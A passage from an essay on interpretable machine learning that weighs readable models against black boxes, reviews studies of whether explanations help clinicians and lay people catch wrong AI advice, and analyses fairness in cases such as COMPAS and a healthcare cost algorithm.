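With a readable model, the explanation is the calculation itself. Take the five-line point score for the risk of arrest within three years of release. Someone released at 23 has two prior arrests, one of them for breaking a local ordinance. They get one point for having at least two prior arrests, one for the ordinance and one for being between 18 and 24. The total is 3, and the printed table gives a risk of 88.1%. The table follows a simple formula:

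risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

At 25, the same person would have 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. At 40, they would have 1 point and a risk of 50%. The defendant's lawyer can check all of this in a minute. If the arrest for the ordinance was a case of mistaken identity, the judge can subtract the points that depend on it. Judges can't adjust a COMPAS score this way. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges who want to consider it have to guess how much to change the score.

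Models with fewer inputs also reduce clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if staff get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three entries, only about 3% will.

These models look as if someone had made them up, but computers find them by solving a hard search problem. For rule lists such as the one CORELS found, the computer minimises

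fraction of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, each additional rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases. A list of 3 rules that gets 33% wrong scores 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36, and beats a list of 10 rules that gets 30% wrong, which scores 0.40. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them at once. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

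Building a model that people can read takes more work than training a black box. Experts have to help choose the features, and many organisations have nobody trained to do this work. A company that charges for each prediction also has little reason to sell a model that customers could copy onto a card.

### The Rashomon set

Why should a short list of rules ever be as accurate as a large network? Rudin's answer is that a data set usually has many good models. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose loss, or average error on the training data, is within a small margin of the best:

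L(f) ≤ L(best model) + θ.

Here f is any model of the type under consideration, and θ is the margin. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models of that type that are in the set.

A larger Rashomon set is more likely to include a readable model. Suppose 526 of 100,000 possible models are readable, and these are scattered at random. If the Rashomon set contains 1% of all models, the chance that it includes at least one readable model is about 1 − 0.99⁵²⁶, or 99.5%. If it contains only 0.1%, the chance falls to 41%.

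Semenova and colleagues admit that the random scattering is artificial. They also prove a version under more natural conditions, which roughly require every complex model to have a simple one close to it. Usually nobody can check in advance whether the set contains a readable model. But when very different methods, such as random forests and neural networks, do about equally well on the same data, the set is probably large and a search for a readable model is worth the effort. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) measures Rashomon ratios on 19 data sets and argues that a larger share of models perform well when the models are simple.

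But a large set of accurate models may not include one that people can read. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) collected every model whose error was within 15% of the best on two standard data sets, and all of them were black boxes. For California house prices, all 16 were boosting models, which add up many small decision trees. For wine quality, 11 were boosting models and the other 16 were forests of trees.

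When there are many good models, people can also choose among them. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster way to find nearly all the good decision trees of limited size for a data set. A doctor could look through them and reject any that treat asthma as protective. This choice matters because models with equal test scores can behave very differently on new data, as D'Amour and colleagues found with image classifiers.

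### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Many researchers assume that readable models are less accurate. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, says that accuracy generally falls as interpretability rises. Rudin calls this a myth. She reprints a well-known graph of the trade-off from an American defence research programme and points out that it isn't based on data and that its axes have no units.

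Rudin's counterexamples are mostly tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or income. The three-rule list from CORELS is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but a readable additive model did just as well and won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm did.

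Rudin develops readable models herself, so evidence from other researchers is useful. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug research tasks in which black boxes were slightly more accurate than decision trees and rule lists. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network for tabular data that is designed to be readable. The network beat ordinary readable models on nearly every data set, which suggests that the ordinary models do lose some accuracy. It roughly matched a standard neural network, though on one data set it was slightly behind two methods that combine many trees.

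According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. They lose accuracy when the answer depends on combinations of many features.

The choice of readable model can also matter a lot. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 tables. Additive models and a method that searches for a formula usually did best at predicting a number, but no method was consistently ahead at choosing between two categories. A poor score from one decision tree therefore doesn't show that a company needs a black box. The study did not test any black boxes, but it cites an earlier comparison as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability.

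For most tabular data, I expect a good readable model to be within a percentage point or two of the best black box's accuracy, and sometimes to match it. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on the decision. One percentage point means 100 more mistakes per 10,000 patients, which a hospital should not dismiss. But a shortcut that nobody can see might cause far more mistakes when the hospital buys a new scanner, and the test score doesn't measure that risk.

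### Images and text

A rule list cannot do much with an image, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, called prototypes. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, it might find that the head resembles one training sparrow's and the throat another's. It then adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each species. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from.

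The comparisons are part of the calculation, unlike a saliency map drawn afterwards. But a large neural network still computes how similar two image patches are, and nobody can read that step. A person can see that the network matched two patches of an X-ray without knowing whether it did so because of the lung tissue or the scanner. This kind of model is easier to read than an ordinary neural network, but much harder to read than a point score.

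Rudin's examples do not include a readable model for open-ended text, and it is hard to imagine one. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* gives a general reason why simpler models fall behind. Each step of a decision tree uses one feature, which works poorly when there is a huge amount of data and no well-defined features. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but she had worked mainly in fields with good tabular data, which some high-stakes problems lack, such as recognising pedestrians from a car.

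### When an approximate explanation is good enough

For these tasks, people have to choose between an imperfect explanation and none. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) takes the more optimistic view that many imperfect explanations are still useful. In one experiment, researchers generated artificial data from four features, so they knew how important each feature was. SHAP's rankings had an average correlation of 0.71 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. That is slightly worse than the 0.8 produced by swapping two neighbours in a correct ranking of four.

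A ranking of this quality is good enough to suggest what to test, as the heat map did with the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Relying on the ranking as evidence that a model does *not* use something is far riskier, because then nobody runs the test that would expose any mistake.

The 0.71 also measures agreement with the pattern in the data, not with the model. Oh and Jin (2026) point out in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model need not show how the world works. The same limit applies to readable models. The rule about asthma was easy to read and matched the data, but a doctor still had to know that it was dangerous.

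Rudin suggests barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well, or at least requiring companies to report how accurate a readable alternative would be. The stricter rule would probably exclude COMPAS, but it would allow a hospital to keep a neural network for X-rays until someone builds a readable model that is just as good.

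## Do explanations help people notice when a model is wrong?

Explanations tend to make people more willing to accept a model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In most experiments, a clinician or a lay person looked at one case at a time and had a few minutes to decide. In these conditions, explanations rarely helped people catch the model's mistakes unless the explanation made the answer easy to check. The experiments don't show whether explanations help an engineer who can spend weeks looking for faults.

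### A biased model and 457 clinicians

People over-rely on a model when they accept a wrong answer that they could have recognised as wrong. In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations prevent this. In 13 American states, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw only the predictions.

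The explanations were heat maps drawn over the X-rays. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that rated pneumonia likely if the patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, so the fault was visible.

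Without any AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The models changed this as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
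| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

Healthcare Dive reports that the heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Even if the improvement is real, about four-fifths of the harm remained. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall to argue that transparency can be counterproductive, but the biased model did slightly more harm without the heat maps. The study is therefore good evidence that heat maps are a poor safeguard, but it gives no evidence that they made the clinicians' mistakes worse.

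Jabbour thinks this is difficult because clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies. Someone who sees brightly coloured bones has to realise that the model is responding to age, and that this is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia. They then have to diagnose the patient without the model's help, as they would have done anyway.

### What 51 studies of medical images found

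*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In 37 of the 51, the explanations were feature attributions such as heat maps.

Of the 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. But more trust helps only if the model is reliable, and just six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to follow wrong advice. Two of these found a benefit and two found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians agreed with the AI 86% of the time on cases it had misclassified.

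The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions, but in one of its examples, nearly all of the gain came from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The extra 0.8 points from the map were not significant, and 31% of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the maps got worse.

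Other relatively rigorous studies in the review were no more favourable to heat maps. When a hospital gave 45 emergency doctors an accurate AI with heat maps during real COVID-19 work, the doctors didn't change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, accuracy fell as the researchers added more detailed explanations. The reviewers also mention an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heat maps did not reduce over-reliance. They had to exclude it because people had designed its explanations by hand.

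One possible reason is that doctors don't look more closely at an explanation when the AI's advice is unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors prescribed treatment for six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, with AI advice that was sometimes unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues report that the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

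The reviewers are more hopeful about two other types of explanation. Example-based explanations show similar past cases, or an altered image that would have changed the model's answer. Concept-based explanations refer to medically meaningful features, such as anatomical landmarks. In a study of 16 clinicians, seeing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ten radiologists found attribution maps for prostate scans hard to interpret and of no clinical use. In a separate study, seven radiologists who used interactive concept-based explanations scored prostate scans more accurately.

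This evidence is still limited. The largest study of example-based explanations had 118 non-expert participants, and its main findings concern understanding, trust and satisfaction. In a study of six clinicians, explanations based on concepts and typical examples increased confidence in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a contrasting experiment in which radiologists did better with explanations that marked features of the X-ray in front of them than with typical examples.

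### Two melanoma studies

Two studies by overlapping teams tested nearly the same system on the same task, telling melanomas from harmless moles. The system names features that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or thick lines, and outlines them on the picture.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, had 116 clinicians diagnose melanoma from pictures in three rounds. The clinicians' average accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and 73.2% when they also saw its explanations. The small increase with explanations could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised the clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. When the AI was wrong, they agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9%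 with them, though this difference was not significant either.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, got a better result with 76 dermatologists. Accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 pictures, so the gain was about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse, and 22 scored the same.

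The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference. The 2025 system was more accurate, and it showed only its highest-confidence explanation, while the 2024 system showed all of its explanations. The dermatologists in 2025 only had to diagnose, whereas the earlier participants also had to rate their confidence and trust. In both studies the explanations came in the last round, so practice may account for part of any gain.

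The two results are compatible with a real benefit of a point or two, which would be worth having. But both studies used ordinary cases, and neither planted a systematic fault for the dermatologists to find.

### Accuracy when the advice is wrong

Average accuracy over all cases can hide how people perform when the model is wrong. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to recognise genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces, before and after seeing an AI's predictions. They chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong about roughly a third of them. On those, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points among geneticists who saw only the predictions, and by nearly the same amount among those who also saw saliency maps. The maps seem to have lowered confidence in these cases slightly more than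 the predictions alone did, so some of the geneticists may have sensed a problem without being able to correct it.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 94 radiographers and students with an AI that was right about only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. Heat maps and the AI's diagnosis generally improved their accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong.

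Written explanations similarly did not help people tell good advice from bad in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They slightly increased how often people responded correctly to an AI's advice, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points depending on how the researchers presented it. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, the physician switched 34% of the time if the model gave no supporting citation and 77% of the time if it gave one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted its advice 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% with one. The answers with citations may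 have differed from those without in other ways too, but the gap is very large.

Expertise probably offers some protection against wrong AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. It is less clear who gains most from explanations overall. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience examining moles gained slightly more, but the 2025 study found no such link.

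### A readable model of apartment prices

Heat maps are vague and may misdescribe the model, so people might do better with a model they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 lay people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first experiment, everyone who had the model saw the same predictions for the same New York apartments. Some could also see the model's formula, which used either two or eight features, while for others the model was a black box.

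People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best, so they had understood it. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how many bedrooms there are. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms add $700,000, which makes the predicted price much too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this price *less* than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

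The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw its formula were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some participants got a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model's price more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

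This is a serious problem for the view that people who can follow a calculation will notice where it goes wrong. But it may not apply to every expert. The participants were online workers paid $1 to $2.50 for the whole task, and they may not have had strong views about how much a third bathroom is worth. A doctor who reads that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia has much more reason to object.

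### Why earlier studies looked better

Many studies have reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to accept its advice would raise their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better to accept all its answers without reading the explanations.

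Suppose a person and an AI disagree in 100 cases, and one of them is right each time. Explanations persuade the person to switch to the AI's answer in ten of those cases, regardless of who is right. If the AI is right in 90 of the 100, the person gains nine correct answers on average and loses one. If it is right in only 50, the person gains five and loses five.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone. But people who were also shown explanations did not do significantly better than those who saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the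 AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Some explanations do help. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI's answer is only that there is a way through, the person must either trust it or solve the maze, but if the AI draws the route, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall.

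Suppose that the AI finds a valid route in 70% of solvable mazes and a person working alone finds one in 80%. A person who checks each route, and solves the maze only when the AI's route is faulty, will succeed in

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94,

or 94% of mazes, as long as the mazes that defeat the AI are no harder than usual for the person. So even an AI that is worse than the person can be a great help if its answers are easy to check. The check has limits, because a faulty route does not prove that there is no way through. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit doesn't help much. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each.

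Whether an explanation lets people check a model's answer depends on the task as well as the method. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying he was born in Ulm is enough to check the answer. Highlighted praise in a film review is not enough to show that the review is favourable, since the critic may later call the film terrible. Similarly, a heat map on an X-ray may mark the correct part of the lung, but the doctor still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia.

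An explanation can also expose a bad reason, as the coloured bones did in Jabbour's study. Fok and Weld argue that this seldom improves decisions, because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, and a bad reason doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. A doctor who rejects the model's reasoning has to start the diagnosis again and has saved no time.

To support their account, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation made the answer easy to check, and in all five, people with AI help outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In the other 24, this happened only three times, and in those three it also happened when the AI gave no explanation. The pattern is striking, but they classified the explanations after the results were published. Correctly predicting the results of new experiments would be more convincing.

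The results from physicians who used a language model fit this account poorly. A citation should make a medical claim easier to check, yet physicians were far more likely to give up a correct answer when the wrong advice included a citation. They may have taken the citation as proof without reading the source. If so, making an answer easier to check helps only when people check it.

Fok and Weld also think that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters less than whether it helps the person verify the answer. A route through a maze is equally useful if the AI guessed the answer and drew the route afterwards. A hospital could reasonably give its doctors explanations that help them check diagnoses, even if those explanations reveal nothing about how the model works.

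Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of over-reliance, given in *Show me the evidence* (2026), which includes any acceptance of a wrong output. They object that two loan applicants may be identical on paper and get the same prediction, but only one of them repays. A bank employee who accepts both predictions has made the same reasonable choice twice, even though one was wrong. They would rather ask whether the person relied on whoever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI.

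### Getting people to think first

Other remedies are meant to make people consider the case for themselves. Writing down an estimate first seems to have helped with the apartment prices. Ud Din and colleagues describe a small study in which ten clinicians became more accurate when they saw the evidence for and against a diagnosis.

Another option is to withhold doubtful predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on acute respiratory failure, the same problem as in Jabbour's study. When the AI withheld a prediction, clinicians were told so and made the decision themselves. This reduced the harm from wrong predictions, but clinicians more often failed to treat a condition that the patient had. The researchers assumed that a way to identify harmful predictions already existed. A hospital would have to build one, and it might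 not detect a bias that nobody had suspected.

### Minutes for a clinician, weeks for a developer

In all these experiments, people made decisions about individual cases. The participants were clinicians in Jabbour's study, the two melanoma studies and the study of geneticists, and lay people in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's and Bansal's. Fok and Weld explicitly limit their account to such decisions, and think explanations may be better suited to debugging and auditing a model.

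A developer has several advantages over a clinician in noticing that a model is wrong. A developer auditing Jabbour's biased model could look at hundreds of heat maps, notice that they repeatedly highlight bones, and compare the predictions for patients just under and just over 80. The developer could also ask a doctor whether the pattern made sense, without delaying anyone's treatment. Each clinician in the study saw only three of the biased predictions, mixed in with others.

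*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a huge number of entries in patients' records. A closer look showed that one of its strong predictors of imminent death was a visit from a priest. That predictor may well be accurate, but the model's predictions could go wrong if a hospital changed when it called the priest.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their own model in the same way. They could see from the formula that it placed an unreasonably high value on extra bathrooms, so they designed apartments on which it would fail. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. But seeing the same formula made their participants worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

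The evidence that explanations help developers consists mostly of cases like these, in which somebody found a fault and published it. The closest things to controlled tests are the experiments in which people judged whether to trust a classifier for huskies and wolves, or whether to recommend one for dog breeds. Their results were mixed, and participants saw only a handful of examples and couldn't run their own tests. An experiment that gave engineers several weeks with a model containing a hidden fault, with and without explanation tools, would be much more informative.

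Until someone runs it, hospitals have better reason to inspect a model before using it than to expect doctors to catch its faults at the bedside. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so clinicians can review it. Jabbour's results suggest that this review would miss many serious faults, even when the explanation shows them clearly.

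## Does seeing a model's reasoning protect against discrimination?

In the best-documented cases of bias, researchers found the bias by comparing how a model treated different groups of people. They didn't need to follow the model's calculation to do this, although knowing more about the model often helped them explain or reduce the bias.

Doshi-Velez and Kim use fairness as an example of incompleteness because people can't fully define it. A bank can stop its loan model from using race, but this may not prevent racial discrimination, and it doesn't cover forms of discrimination that nobody at the bank has thought of.

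### A model that never sees ethnicity

Suppose a bank has records of 100 past applicants from each of two ethnic groups, A and B, who were equally likely to repay. Its loan officers were prejudiced and approved 60% of group A but only 30% of group B. Most of group A live in the north of the city and most of group B in the south:

| District | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Approved by loan officers |
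|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 20 | 48 + 6 = 54% |
| South | 20 | 80 | 12 + 24 = 36% |

The bank now trains a model to predict the officers' decisions from the applicant's district alone. The most accurate rule is to approve everyone in the north and refuse everyone in the south. This rule approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, which doubles the gap between the groups from 30 to 60 percentage points. The model is not given applicants' ethnicity, but their district acts as a proxy for it.

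This model could hardly be easier to read, but a reader who doesn't know where the two groups live would see nothing wrong with it. Real models can also combine many weaker proxies. In a paper included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note that an address often predicts race fairly accurately and that word choice may reveal gender. Removing all the proxies may leave nothing to predict with. In the same reader, Kusner and Loftus point out that even a count of previous offences can reflect biased policing.

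### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

One common measure of fairness is equal selection rates, meaning the model approves the same share of each group. American employment guidelines use a looser version, in which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If an employer hires 25% of female applicants, it should hire at least 20% of male applicants.

Another measure is equal error rates. For loans, this means the model refuses the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group, and approves the same share of those who would default.

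These measures conflict when different shares of each group would repay. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 30 of 100 in the other. A perfect model approves exactly the applicants who would repay, so its error rates are zero for both groups, but its selection rates are 60% and 30%. To select 45% of each group, the bank would have to refuse 15 people in the first group who would repay and lend to 15 people in the second who would default.

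The conflict doesn't depend on the model being perfect. In any group,

selection rate = F + b × (T − F),

where b is the share of the group who would repay, T is the share of those people whom the model approves, and F is the share of the others whom it approves. Equal error rates mean that T and F are the same for both groups. If b differs, the selection rates can then be equal only if T = F, and such a model approves good and bad applicants equally often, which makes it useless.

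An explanation doesn't show the bank which measure to choose. If the bank chooses equal error rates, it also treats the repayment record as a fair standard. Kusner and Loftus point out that employers who discriminate against disabled people can make it harder for them to repay a loan, and a model with equal error rates would carry that disadvantage into lending.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

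American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared one widely used algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital.

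The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%.

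The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, mistrust and discrimination by doctors all reduce the care that Black patients receive. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately therefore had to underestimate how ill they were.

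Feature attributions would probably not have revealed this. They might have shown that expensive treatment and serious diagnoses raised a patient's score, which would have been true and looked sensible. An audit of the cost predictions would also have found almost no bias. The researchers found the problem because they compared the scores with patients' health rather than their costs.

The target was no secret either. The whole industry predicted costs, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they did so. Yet Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* quotes Obermeyer as saying that "no one caught it", including the manufacturer, the hospitals and the doctors. Anyone could have objected that cost is a poor measure of need, but only patients' records showed how large the problem was.

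Knowing the target did, however, allow the researchers to explain the bias. As they point out, outsiders who study a proprietary algorithm can usually document a disparity but only guess at its cause. Here they could test their explanation by training three new models that differed only in what they predicted:

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
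|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer then confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

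Doctors corrected little of the bias, although they saw information from the records of patients with fairly high scores and could decide whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, random selection would have given 18.3%, and selecting those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that manufacturers should run basic audits before a product reaches patients.

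### What secrecy left unsettled about COMPAS

The dispute over COMPAS, the proprietary score for the risk of rearrest, began with another comparison of outcomes. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. The scores were right for 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants, but the errors differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of Black and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

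Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same risk for both races, a property called calibration. Both sides could be right. Suppose that 60% of people with a high-risk rating are arrested again, and 20% of people with a low-risk rating, whichever of two groups they belong to:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 60 | 30 |
| Rated high risk and arrested again | 36 | 18 |
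| Rated low risk | 40 | 70 |
| Rated low risk and arrested again | 8 | 14 |
| Not arrested again | 56 | 68 |
| Share of those not arrested again who were rated high risk | 24/56 = 43% | 12/68 = 18% |

People with the same rating reoffend at the same rate in both groups, but among people who don't reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in the other group to be rated high-risk. Loftus and colleagues cite proofs that a score can't be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups except in special cases, such as when its predictions are perfect or both groups reoffend equally often. Publishing the formula for COMPAS would not have removed this conflict.

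Seeing the model's reasoning would have helped determine whether COMPAS relies on race or proxies for it. ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the scores and found that Black defendants got higher ones even after it accounted for age, sex and criminal history. That analysis assumed that each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount, as Northpointe's documentation implied.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested the documentation's claim that the score changes with age in a straight line. They looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors and so should show the effect of age alone. These scores did fall with age, but by about 0.056 per year up to 33, by 0.032 from then until 50, and by 0.021 after that.

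Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average, so a wrong estimate of how age affects the score can look like an effect of race. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the COMPAS score, adding race hardly helped them predict the remainder. With one method, the typical error fell only from 0.533 to 0.524. They conclude that COMPAS probably depends on race weakly, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal history.

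However, Rudin and colleagues had no data on 22 of the questionnaire items used to calculate the score, which cover education, work and drug use. The form includes a question about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and the answer could be a proxy for class and perhaps for race. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS can check their reconstruction. ProPublica had similarly complained that defendants and the public could not see what might be causing the disparity.

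*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) goes too far in describing ProPublica's findings as "not validated". Its doubts about the claim of what COMPAS relies on are well founded, but the difference in error rates has held up. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's data that had raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%, but correcting it had little effect on the error rates.

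Secrecy also harmed individuals. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner denied parole, found an error on his COMPAS form, but he couldn't show that it had changed his score because he didn't have the formula. A legal right to reasons would have helped him only if those reasons included how his score was calculated. Comparing average outcomes by race could not have uncovered a mistake on one person's form.

People can still disagree about whether a model is fair when they can see exactly how it works. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based on age alone is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Because everyone can see what the age model does, they can argue directly about whether courts should penalise people for being young, whereas they have to argue about what COMPAS does before they can argue about whether it is fair.

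### Race in X-rays

In the loan example, someone who knew the city could recognise the proxy, but Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found one that nobody could identify. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, they trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists don't expect to be able to do. On X-rays, the networks had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from other hospitals.

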